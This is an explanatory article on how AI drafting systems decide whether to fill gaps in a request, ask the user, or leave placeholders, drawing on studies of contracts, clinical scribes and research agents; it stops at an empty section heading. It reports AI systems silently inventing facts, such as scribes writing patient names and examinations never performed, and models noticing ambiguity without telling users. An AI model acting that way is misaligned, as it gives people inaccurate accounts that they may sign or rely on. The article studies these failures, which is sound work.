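# How AI drafting systems should decide which gaps to fill themselves and which to hand back to a human

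## What a gap in a draft is and what a system can do with it

An AI drafting system writes a document at a person's request, such as a contract, a clinical note, a police report, or a letter to a landlord. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce similar text. The request seldom contains everything the document needs. A doctor may dictate a note without the dose, or a tenant may complain about a leak without saying when it began. For each gap, the system can find the missing information, infer it, write around it, or hand the gap back to the person. Developers of legal software faced this choice in the 1970s and interface designers took it up in the 1990s, but language models have made it harder.

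### A contract with five gaps

A seller who wants a contract of sale writes to a drafting system, "I am selling a car to Reed Thomas," and adds, "He will pick it up on December 20th 2024." The contract must state the names of both parties, which car is being sold, the price, the date of the sale, who handles delivery, and whether the seller sells the car "as-is", so the buyer accepts any defects, or remains liable for them. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) uses this text and these requirements in an experiment.

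| The contract needs | The seller's text supplies | Gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's name | Reed Thomas | No |
| Seller's name | "I" | Yes |
| The particular car | "a car" | Yes |
| Price | Nothing | Yes |
| Date of sale | A pick-up date | Yes |
| Who handles delivery | The buyer picks the car up | No |
| As-is, or seller liable | Nothing | Yes |

The seller mentions neither delivery nor the sale date by name, but a system can safely infer only delivery. If Reed Thomas picks the car up, the buyer handles delivery, and no further fact could change that. The sale date doesn't follow from the pickup date, because the buyer and seller might sign and settle payment on the 13th and leave the car in the seller's drive until the 20th. A contract that put the sale on the 20th would then be wrong, and so would any registration deadline counted from it.

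One way to tell the cases apart is to add a sentence and check whether it contradicts the draft. The seller's text is consistent with "We are signing a week earlier" but not with "I will drive it over to his house." Linguists call an inference cancelable when the speaker can withdraw it like this without contradiction, and a cancelable inference leaves the gap open however natural it feels. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models on instructions for building with coloured blocks. One instruction calls for a row of three yellow blocks and then two more on top of the leftmost, with no colour given for those two, though yellow is the obvious guess. When the models asked questions, they nearly always asked about the missing colour or number, and only four of 168 questions concerned position. So models can identify this kind of gap in a simple setting. In the car example,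 however, the model asked about the other four gaps but entered December 20 as the date of sale without asking.

### What counts as a gap

A gap is a fact, choice or commitment that the document needs but the request and supplied material do not settle. A request with such a gap is underspecified.

What a document needs depends on its document model. Lauritsen and Gordon's *Toward a General Theory of Document Modeling* defines this as a set of statements about what a document of a given type should and should not be like, each with a strength ranging from required to prohibited. If the model is empty, every document satisfies it and nothing can be missing. The seller's contract has five gaps only because somebody wrote down what a contract of sale must contain.

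*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely when something is settled. A quantity is known if it has the same value in every complete state of affairs that fits both the rules of the problem and the facts supplied so far. If two or more values are possible, the problem is underspecified. The buyer handles delivery in every state of affairs that fits the seller's text, but the sale date varies from one to the next.

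*HiddenLens* (2026), which deals with software requirements, defines a gap slightly differently, based on what the text states. Hidden assumptions are the propositions that a competent software architect would need to assume to implement a requirement correctly, but that the requirement doesn't state outright. This definition includes assumptions that nobody put on a list, such as the seller's contract assuming that the seller has the right to sell the car. *HiddenLens* separates hidden assumptions from ambiguity (stated, but open to conflicting readings) and vagueness (stated, but not precisely enough). That separation matters less for drafting, because a contract that says only "a car" is merely vague but still doesn't identify the car being sold.

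Many gaps are choices that someone has yet to make. Both parties presumably know the price, but the seller may never have thought about liability for defects, and the contract will bind the seller to whatever it contains. Until the seller decides, a system has no answer to find. Much of what models find missing is of this kind. In *Asking but Missing* (2026), a study of requests to query data, between 69% and 78% of the points that models raised concerned the user's preferences, far more than concerned facts or methods.

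An error in the supplied material is a different problem from a gap. Suppose the agreed price is $475 and the seller types $4,750. A search for gaps will miss this because the contract has a price. To find the mistake, the system has to doubt what the user supplied and check it against another source. The remedies differ too. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, cites a finding by Yohanes Andre Setiawan that explicitly instructing small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but fails when it is misleading. Having a system doubt everything is not safe either. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) treats finding false assumptions in a question as a separate task, and its main result is that doing this task poorly makes ordinary question answering worse.

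The two problems are easy to confuse. Lauritsen and Westermann counted misspelled words as "flaws" alongside missing facts, and in two cases their model asked the user to fix or confirm spelling it could have handled itself.

### Six options

Take the sale date, and suppose the system has noticed that it is open. It can do six things.

1. Look the answer up. If the seller's messages with Reed Thomas are on file and they fix a day, the contract can read: "The sale takes place on December 13, 2024."
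2. Infer a value and use it without telling the reader, which is a silent fill: "The sale takes place on December 20, 2024."
3. Infer a value, use it and declare it, which is a flagged assumption: "The sale takes place on December 20, 2024 [assumed from the pick-up date; please confirm]."
4. Use wording that does not need the detail: "The sale takes effect on the day the second party signs."
5. Ask a clarifying question: "Will you complete the sale when Mr Thomas collects the car, or on another day?"
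6. Leave a placeholder, a visible mark for a person to replace: "The sale takes place on [date of sale: seller to supply]."

Asking a question and leaving a placeholder are both handbacks, since each returns the gap to a person. They differ mainly in timing, because a question needs an answer before or during drafting, while a placeholder can wait until somebody reads the draft.

The seller cannot tell from the contract whether the system looked up the sale date or silently filled it in. Looking things up may also make silent fills more likely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models given retrieved documents became less likely to ask for clarification or indicate that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A system given a folder of messages that never mention the sale date could therefore be more likely to fill in a date without asking.

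Wording around a gap works well for the date but hardly at all for the price. "At the price the parties have agreed" is grammatical, but it omits the price, which the contract was supposed to state.

A system fills gaps silently many times per page, for example when it picks the closing formula of a letter or the order of the clauses, and nobody minds. Silent fills become a problem when the value matters and the reader has no reason to check it. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls this the "silent failure": told to "clean up" some data, an agent assumes that the user wants incomplete rows deleted and writes code that deletes them. This was the most common failure when the agent had only a single turn.

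*ClarEval* and OpenAI disagree about flagged assumptions. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure too, because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, is more lenient. Its rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, allows a model to ask, state its assumptions, guess the most likely reading, or suggest what further information would improve the answer. It adds that a trivial question may be better put as an assumption that the user can correct. For drafting, OpenAI's position seems more useful, provided that somebody reads the flag before the document goes out. The rule doesn't mention placeholders, presumably because OpenAI wrote it for conversation, where an answer with a blank in it would be odd.

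### From fixed questions to plausible values

Early drafting software used two of these options, the question and the placeholder. Sprowl (1979), in *Automating the Legal Reasoning Process*, described a processor built at the American Bar Foundation that used ordinary legal forms as its program. A lawyer typed a will with bracketed descriptions where the client's details belonged, as in "I, [the name of the testator]", and the computer turned each bracket into a question. One answer could settle several blanks, as when the answer to "Is the testator a man?" also settled "husband or wife" and "he or she". The prototype also produced an accidental silent fill because, to save computing effort, it compared only the first eight characters of each bracket, ignoring spaces. Any two blanks beginning "the name o" therefore counted as the same blank.

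A parallel line of work led to HotDocs, which became a standard product for law firms. AbacusNext's *Origins of Document Assembly*, a vendor's own account, traces this work to the early 1970s, when two law professors at Brigham Young University noticed that a lawyer's interview for a will closely follows a decision tree. For example, the lawyer asks whether the client is married and, if so, asks for the spouse's name. According to the HotDocs help pages, the program generates its interview from the variables in a template, and if the user skips a question, it can print the variable's name in the finished document, as ***EmployeeName*** or [EmployeeName].

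A person wrote the list of questions beforehand. NJSBA's *What Is Document Assembly* (2023), a bar association paper, stresses that the template's designer controls the entire sequence and content of the interview. Conditions could skip the question about a spouse's name for an unmarried client, but no question could appear that the designer had not foreseen. Gordon's *A Theory Construction Approach to Legal Document Assembly* describes the main difficulty at this stage as deciding which parts of a document stay constant and which become fields. In effect, a lawyer decided once, for all clients, which gaps to hand back, and the software handed back all of them.

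Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research added the idea that a program might decide case by case whether to act or ask. His 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, sets out twelve principles for interfaces in which person and machine share the initiative. It illustrates them with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment, weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks, and then waited, asked or went ahead. When it went ahead, it filled in the calendar entry and let the user edit its guesses. When it could not work out the day, it opened a view of the whole week. Horvitz describes this as a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. A drafting system does something similar when it chooses wording that does not need the missing detail. Researchers still draw on the paper.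 *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites two of the principles, on uncertainty about a user's goals and on using dialogue to resolve it, as background to its method for training assistants to ask.

Neither kind of program could have invented a price for the car. HotDocs had no value to print until someone typed one, and LookOut only extracted dates and times from messages. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes the move in legal drafting from fixed templates to models that generate coherent drafts with much less human intervention. But such a model can also invent a plausible seller's name, price or warranty clause, in the same confident prose as the parts that came from the seller. An unanswered question, which used to leave a row of asterisks, may now leave no visible sign in the draft.

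Mohammadi's experiment gives an idea of how often this happens. He gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. One model made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the other about 90%. A stronger model judging the same answers put the figures at 85% and 93%. When he added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to answer only from the material and admit where it ran out, the rates fell to 0% and 6% by the first judge's count. The questions were advisory and didn't involve contracts, but such a steep drop suggests that the models fill gaps more by default than because they can't avoid it. The unsupported claims that remained were subtler, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". A drafting system drops a qualifier in the same way when it turns "he'll probably come on the 20th" into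 "the Buyer shall collect the car on December 20".

### Over-asking and under-asking

A system over-asks when it hands back gaps it should have filled, and under-asks when it fills gaps it should have handed back. *PACT* (2026), a study of household robots and the people they assist, uses the same two terms and found that asking more often did not reliably make the asking more efficient.

When a system asks too many questions, the user immediately loses time and attention and waits longer for the draft. These losses make up the interruption cost of a question. If the system asks the seller who will deliver the car, the seller has to repeat something already written, and after a few questions like that may stop reading them carefully. When a system asks too few questions, the harm comes later and often falls on someone else. Reed Thomas also signs the contract, but he took no part in the exchange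 with the drafting system and had no chance to correct the date. Sometimes the harm can't be undone. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. A builder will probably hear about needless questions within the day, while a wrong sale date may surface in a dispute a year later, or never, so complaints alone are a poor guide to which failure is worse.

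Answering a good question can save the user some checking later. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt less need to double-check its responses than people whose assistant did not (average ratings of 5.1 against 5.7), and they were somewhat more satisfied. They may not have been right to check less, since a draft can contain errors even when the user feels reassured. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting without asking may be best when the system is sure enough of what the user wants, or when the user can easily correct the result. For example, a seller can easily correct a wrong date in an unsigned draft, but only if they notice it.

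Reducing wrong guesses about gaps tends to increase needless questions, and vice versa. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested language agents that turn an engineer's written brief into a structural design problem. Allowing the main model to ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, five of them on briefs with a gap that would have changed the design. But it also asked 45 questions on briefs that had left nothing out. Restricting the agent to questions about values it had tagged as assumed eliminated the needless questions, but also lost three correct results because the agent tagged the relevant values and then did not ask about them.

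## Finding the gaps

A drafting system has to notice a gap before it can ask about it or mark it. The simplest method is to ask the model whether anything is missing, but this has limits. Using logic puzzles with hidden facts, Huang and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But the models underestimated how much was missing, and when a problem needed two or more facts, they often couldn't say which, even when told how many. On *AbsenceBench* (2025), models also did badly at spotting what had been deleted from a document, even with the original beside it, and a drafting system never has the original.

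It helps to give the model something more definite to check, such as a list of required elements, the details in a finished draft, or the differences between several drafts.

### Checking the request against a list

The system takes a list of what this type of document must contain and looks for words in the request that settle each item. Listing seems to help catch omissions in general. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that automated judges of clinical notes caught more omissions when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note.

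The car contract comes from an experiment with this procedure. Lauritsen and Westermann wrote requirements for a letter to a landlord, a contract of sale and an employment contract, and then five flawed texts for each, most of them missing facts. They used the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the results describe an older model. In the first prompt, they gave the model the requirements and a flawed text, and told it to return one question per flaw and to ask for nothing outside the requirements. They answered the questions themselves, then used a second prompt to have the model write a corrected document.

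| Document | Questions covered everything missing | Corrected text met the requirements | Corrected text free of made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to landlord | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contract of sale | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Employment contract | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Each document type has five texts, so each text counts for 20 points. This means the model asked about everything missing in 14 of 15 texts, but only one of the five employment contracts met the requirements.

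The employment contract was a fixed template with five slots, one of which decided whether a section on seminar days appeared. The text outside the slots had to stay unchanged. The model found all the empty slots, but it also asked about the fixed text, for example how many seminar days the employee would get and when the job would start. When the researchers answered, the model wrote the answers into the fixed text. In one contract it also mishandled the optional section. Most of the damage came from the model using the answers to questions it didn't need to ask. With a fixed template, a builder can avoid this by using ordinary code to insert the answers.

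The author of a list can leave things out, and some of the model's unwanted questions pointed to such omissions. A lawyer might well want to know how the tenant had contacted the landlord, whether the landlord had replied, or what would happen if a buyer never collected a bicycle. A builder could keep such questions from the user but review them occasionally to improve the list.

### The date in the car contract

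A list can also miss a gap when the request contains a value of the right kind that belongs to something else. For example, the model mistook the pick-up date for the date of sale. The contract Lauritsen and Westermann published also gives December 20 as the day the parties enter into it, and has the buyer collect the car "on the date of sale".

The researchers nevertheless found no hallucinations, because they counted only entirely new facts, and the date was already in the seller's text. They did report that in one sale contract the model missed that the sale and the delivery may fall on different days. This presumably explains both 80% scores, although they also write that all five contracts contained every required element.

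The 20th was a reasonable guess for the sale date, but the model should have flagged it as an assumption, because the date could matter a great deal if someone damages the car on the 15th. Someone selling a $475 car probably takes the money and hands over the keys on the same day, and a friend helping with the paperwork would guess the 20th too. The seller could also catch a wrong date by reading the contract before signing it. Lauritsen and Westermann deliberately allowed details that stem directly from a stated fact, such as financial loss from a ruined laptop, but the sale date is a cancelable inference and doesn't stem from the pick-up date in that way. The seller already had four questions from the model to answer, and a fifth would have taken a few seconds.

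An easy improvement is to make the model quote the words that settle each element. For the date of sale, it would have to quote "He will pick it up on December 20th 2024", and the system or a person can then detect that the sentence gives the pickup date instead.

### Tracing every detail to a source

Another procedure starts from a complete draft. The system picks out every name, amount, date and promise, and looks for a passage in the supplied material that supports each one. If it finds none, the model has probably filled a gap.

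Tracing catches things that nobody would put on a list. In Lauritsen and Westermann's experiment, one tenant wrote that a leak had ruined their computer. In the corrected letter, GPT-4o called the computer "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and added financial loss and significant inconvenience. The researchers didn't count this as a hallucination, though they accepted that it could be an embellishment. A trace would show that the tenant wrote nothing about using the computer for work, which the landlord may well ask about.

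Tracing fails when a value appears in the source but describes something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI agents that run experiments and write up the results. They checked 211 reported results by hand against the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. Only six of these had no source. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for computing overhead, but in the files it was a running time in seconds. The date of sale in the car contract is the same kind of error.

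Searching for the value alone is therefore almost useless as a check. In this study, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better when given the three most likely sources for each number, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that uses no language model. It works in three steps:

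1. Find every entry in the result files that matches the reported number after rounding.
2. Score how many words the text around the number shares with the entry's label and location.
3. Repeat the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers in the same sentence, and approve the original only if its score passes a threshold and beats all of theirs.

The checker approved 85 numbers, of which 78 had proper support. But it approves only about a third of the numbers that deserve it. In the papers the researchers held back for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it didn't approve were fine. A drafting system that handed back every detail it couldn't verify would therefore ask far too many questions. The checker and the language model work better together. When both approved a number, they were right 51 times out of 52. It's unclear how well the word matching would carry over to ordinary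 drafting, because a seller's message lacks the labels that result files have, and terms such as "Reed" and "the Buyer" have no words in common.

Tracing also can't find what the draft leaves out. A contract with no clause on defects has no detail about defects to trace, so the list is still necessary.

### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

Even when every claim has a source, the document may not be the one the user needed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a test framework called UNDERSPEC-DR to examine this problem in deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations.

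One study began by examining what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks and rewrote each question until the answer satisfied them. DR Tulu couldn't hold a conversation, so each rewritten question had to stand on its own, which made it easy to see what the user had added. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final one contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison. Some lacked more than one of these. Three researchers are a small sample, and tenants or doctors may leave out different things.

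The team then had a model degrade complete questions from three existing benchmarks by cutting the scope, replacing technical terms with generic ones ("pain relievers" for "non-aspirin NSAIDs"), removing preferences, or all of these at once. Two researchers reviewed every rewritten question. To test realism, the team also degraded the three users' own final questions and asked GPT-4o to tell the results from the users' real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in the other, not much better than guessing.

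Three agents answered both the complete and the degraded questions, and a judge model scored all the answers against the complete question. When as much information as possible had been removed from the questions, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Missing preferences lowered scores the least. But the share of citations that supported their claims barely changed, going from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

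In one example, the complete question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The search logs show that when questions lacked scope or precise terms, fewer of the agents' search words came from the user's question, and in most cases more of them appeared in neither the question nor any document retrieved so far. Presumably these words came from the model's training. So the agents filled the gap while choosing what to search for, then found genuine sources for their own version of the question. Tracing claims to those sources can't reveal the mistake. Wen and colleagues suggest that the share of search words with no traceable origin could serve as a warning that the request is incomplete.

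Some omissions do no harm. When the severity was removed from a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema, the answer still covered severe cases and got full marks.

The agents seldom noticed that anything was missing. On the most degraded questions, they showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, while the other two agents did so in at most 2%. When agents noticed the problem but didn't ask about it, they stated an assumption and carried on.

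### Whether stating an assumption makes a draft worse

In three of the four kinds of degraded question, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. This is weak evidence against flagging assumptions, because nobody assigned agents to state assumptions or to keep quiet. The researchers attribute the result to differences in difficulty. An agent may overlook a gap when the missing detail is easy to guess, and notice it when several readings are plausible. The second kind of question would get worse answers whatever the agent wrote about its assumptions.

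This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The comparison also pools all the agents and benchmarks, even though behaviour varied widely across them. On the most degraded questions, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of runs on one benchmark and in about 13% on each of the other two, so the runs with a stated assumption and the runs without one differ in their questions as well as in the agent's behaviour. A fair test would give the same agent the same question twice, requiring a stated assumption one time and forbidding it the other.

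The judge compared each report with the complete question and gave no credit for a flag that would let a reader correct a wrong guess, though allowing that correction is the main reason to flag an assumption in a contract or a letter. The finding still shows that declaring a guess doesn't improve it. When a question about the trapping nets of one species of fungus mentioned only "a fungus", DR Tulu announced that it would cover two kinds of structure, and its score dropped from 0.75 to 0.25. If the researchers are right about difficulty, noticing an ambiguity is itself useful evidence, and a system that notices one should lean towards handing it back.

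### Comparing several drafts

A system can also write the same document several times and see where the drafts disagree. If ten drafts of the car contract contain ten different prices, the request hasn't settled the price. This needs neither a list nor a source. ClarifyGPT, a method for programming tasks, works this way: it generates several programs, groups them by how they behave on test inputs, and asks the user a question if there is more than one group. For documents, the system has to compare the values in each clause, because two drafts can word the same term differently. (Agreement between drafts can also serve as a measure of confidence.)

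The method misses gaps that the model fills the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. When the researchers tested three models on deliberately flawed versions of simple programming tasks, ten samples behaved identically on between 50% and 73% of tasks. Some of those programs were right, but agreement alone doesn't show which.

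They also simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT, using GPT-4.1-mini. Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36% to 51%. But the model still wrote a wrong program without asking any question on 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of those failures don't come from gaps. On the hardest benchmark, models agreed on wrong answers about as often when the instructions were complete, so they probably couldn't solve the problems. The questions could also fail to address the actual gap, because they concerned only differences between the model's own drafts. For example, if two wrong programs differ in how they treat an unusual input, the user gets a question about unusual inputs.

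More drafts help slowly. Suppose that *k* independent drafts all agree. Then, with confidence 1 − *δ*, the chance that the next draft differs is at most *ε*, where

*k* = log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*).

If ten drafts match, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a different one is below about 26%. Showing that the chance is below 1% takes about 300 matching drafts. Even then, the match only tells us what the model would write, not whether it is correct. All 300 drafts of a contract could put the sale on December 20, and that date could still be wrong.

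Comparing drafts from different models, or from reworded requests, might expose some of these shared guesses. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41% of unstated requirements by default, but that prompts with such omissions were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Builders therefore have reason to repeat the search for gaps whenever they switch models. If they know the correct result, they can also catch consistent mistakes that a comparison of drafts would miss. *LHAW* (2026) does this by treating missing information as critical if agents consistently fail without it. This method works for building a test but not for a live request, where nobody has the correct contract yet.

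### Noticing a gap and not asking

A system may find a gap and still not act on it. Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, most from 2024 or earlier, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When the task was to answer the questions, the models asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. When the task was to judge whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity without mentioning it, and they suspect this is because training rewards direct answers.

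The models may be worse at detecting ambiguity than this suggests, because they also flagged many clear questions. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished between the two. Turning every flag into a question would overwhelm the user. With reference passages, GPT-4o was more selective, flagging 62% of the ambiguous questions and 36% of the clear ones.

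GPT-4o asked about only 0.5% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, but it asked about everything missing in 14 of Lauritsen and Westermann's 15 texts. Both the tasks and the instructions were very different. Lauritsen and Westermann gave the model a list and a separate step just for asking questions. It therefore seems sensible to look for gaps separately from drafting, and to let fixed rules in the software decide what happens to each gap so that the drafting model can't skip any.

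Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 48 computer tasks, leaving the goal, the context or the constraints unclear or unstated. When the constraints were unstated, the agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke an intended constraint in every task they completed. This result is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule that nobody mentioned, but the agents could have asked. *AM-Bench* also varied the harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Across all the incomplete versions of the tasks, agents asked in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth. The rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so builders may have considerable influence over how often a system asks.

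An unstated constraint is especially hard to find because it leaves no blank in the document. If a tenant's flatmates have agreed not to threaten legal action and nobody tells the system, a letter that threatens it will look complete. Checking sources and comparing drafts may both miss the problem, since every claim may have a source and ten drafts may all contain the threat. A list can catch it if it always includes a question about what the letter must not say.

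## Sorting gaps by who holds the answer

Before a system fills the gaps it is confident about, it should work out where each answer could come from, because that determines which of the six options are open. It can look up a registration number only if some record contains it, and asking a question helps only if the person asked can answer it. If the seller hasn't decided whether to sell the car as-is, a system that is 95% sure of "as-is" is only predicting the seller's decision, and putting that clause in the contract would present the prediction as the seller's own choice.

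### Five places an answer can be

| Where the answer is | Example | Options that fit |
|---|---|---|
| In a record the system could consult | The car's registration number | Look it up; if that fails, ask or leave a placeholder |
| In the supplied text, after some reasoning | Who handles delivery, if the buyer will pick the car up | Fill it silently |
| Only in somebody's memory | What the tenant saw when the ceiling leaked | Ask, leave a placeholder, or write around it |
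| In a choice somebody has yet to make | Price, liability for defects | Ask or leave a placeholder, perhaps with a marked proposal |
| Nowhere yet | The mileage on the day of handover | Leave a placeholder for later, or use wording that works whatever the answer is |

Records can fill many gaps. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 events from simulated customer-service tasks by where the missing information was. It was in sources such as databases and company policies in 89.1% of events, and with the user in the other 10.9%. In one example, an agent asked a traveller for a ticket number that its own tools could have returned. Records would fill a much smaller share of the gaps for a private seller with no files, but that seller would be just as annoyed to be asked for something the system could look up.

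A system that searches for missing fields will list some that it can fill by inference from the supplied text. These aren't strictly gaps, but the system needs every premise to fill them. For example, if a patient says that the pain began yesterday, the system can only guess the date of onset unless it knows the date of the appointment.

Only a person can supply what they saw, felt or did. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) examined language models that inferred young people's mental health from their social media conversations. In several cases, the model's reasoning included a statement that evidence about the person's experience was missing, but the model still gave a low score on the questionnaire item, as if no evidence of a problem meant no problem. A clinician who writes "no known allergies" without asking about them makes the same mistake. The question also has to be one the person can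 answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, gives the example of asking a user about the internal state of a cache manager, which a typical user can't know. Similarly, a tenant can report where the water came through but not which pipe failed.

When the gap is a choice, the system can, for example, draft both versions of a liability clause and ask the seller which one they want. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, categorizes this as "proceeds and asks", separate from asking and waiting.

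Some answers don't exist yet. Huang and colleagues point out that in medicine, filling a gap may mean ordering a test or running a clinical study. If the system presses the user for an answer that doesn't exist yet, the user can only guess. The draft can leave a blank instead, such as a line in a contract for the mileage, which the parties fill in at handover.

Where the answer to a gap is held can also change. A price, for example, is a choice until the parties agree on it. After that they remember it, and once one of them confirms it in a message, there is a record. A builder therefore can't permanently label "price" as something to ask about, and the system has to check for a record each time.

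### Sorting the gaps in the car sale

| Gap | Where the answer probably is | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's name | The user's account | Look it up |
| The particular car | A registration document, if the system has access | Look it up; ask if the seller owns two cars |
| Price | The seller's memory, or a choice if they are still haggling | Ask |
| Date of sale | The seller's memory, or a choice | Ask; if the parties haven't fixed a date, use the day the second party signs |
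| As-is, or seller liable | A choice | Ask |

If the system has access to the right records, it needs to ask three questions instead of five, and it can ask them in one message. But the person making the request may not have the authority to answer all of them. An assistant who types the request for the car's owner may know the price but not be allowed to accept liability. Reed Thomas also has a say in the price and the as-is clause, so the seller's answers determine only what the draft should propose to him.

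### Letting the system sort

Li and colleagues built a router, PROUR, that does part of this sorting automatically. At each step, a model proposes several readings of what the user wants (five in the experiments) and estimates how likely each possible next action is under each reading. If different readings lead to different actions, the router asks the user. If the right action remains uncertain within a single reading, the router looks for more facts.

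The calculation uses entropy, *H*, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Let *p*ₖ be the probabilities of the next actions under reading *k*, and *p̄* their average over all readings. Then

*H*(*p̄*) = [*H*(*p̄*) − mean *H*(*p*ₖ)] + mean *H*(*p*ₖ).

The part in brackets is uncertainty about what the user wants, and the last term is uncertainty about the world. Suppose a traveller asks for "a later flight", which is equally likely to mean later today or later this week. If the first reading always leads to the 6 p.m. flight and the second always leads to Friday's, the total is one bit, all of it in the brackets. If the system is instead split evenly between those flights under both readings, because it has no data on which has seats, the total is still one bit, but all of it is in the last term. When both parts are high, the router asks the user first, because the answer may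 change what it should look up.

On simulated shop and airline tasks, a small model succeeded 17.4% of the time without the router. Its success rate was 22.9% with a router that could only look things up, 25.2% with one that could only ask, and 28.2% with the full router. These rates are low, but the pattern suggests that asking and looking up solve different problems.

The router, like a comparison of drafts, misses gaps that the model always fills the same way. If all five readings assume the seller wants as-is terms, the part in brackets is zero and the router doesn't trigger a question. A system designer who wants the seller to make that choice needs a rule for that type of gap that applies even when the model shows no uncertainty.

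### What clinical scribes write when they don't know

An ambient scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for a clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The products' workings aren't public, but their notes show what can happen when a system fills gaps without regard to who has the answer.

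The researchers looked for errors in two steps:

1. **Discovery.** Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, eleven times for one known type of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
2. **Verification.** Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, compared each of those candidates with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

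This left 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors, since different passes often found the same error. At least one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

Some of the worst errors were physical examination findings in notes of telephone calls. Two of the three products included these, across ten consultations. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has a physical examination section describing the rash. In cases like this, the scribe recorded what the patient reported as something the clinician had observed.

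The scribes also invented identities. One patient's name was inaudible, and the note called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". There were 93 findings of this kind. In another 44, a scribe turned a relative time into a calendar date, such as when a pain that "started yesterday" became one that began on August 9, 2026.

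The researchers gave the products no patient records, which would often have supplied the name and sex. A scribe in a clinic would also have the appointment date, so it could properly work out what "yesterday" meant. Excluding the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still had at least one verified failure. That figure isn't an estimate for a scribe connected to patient records, which might avoid other errors too. The invented names still matter for drafting, because when the audio failed, these products wrote a specific name where a blank would have been correct. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products flagged something unknown, so the study doesn't show how often they filled gaps without flagging them.

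Not all the failures are filled gaps. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribe products recorded the splint as applied, even though the correction was in the transcript. The groups that look most like filled gaps (invented identities, dates, years and examinations) make up 200 of the 618 findings, or about a third.

### How much the rate depends on the reviewer

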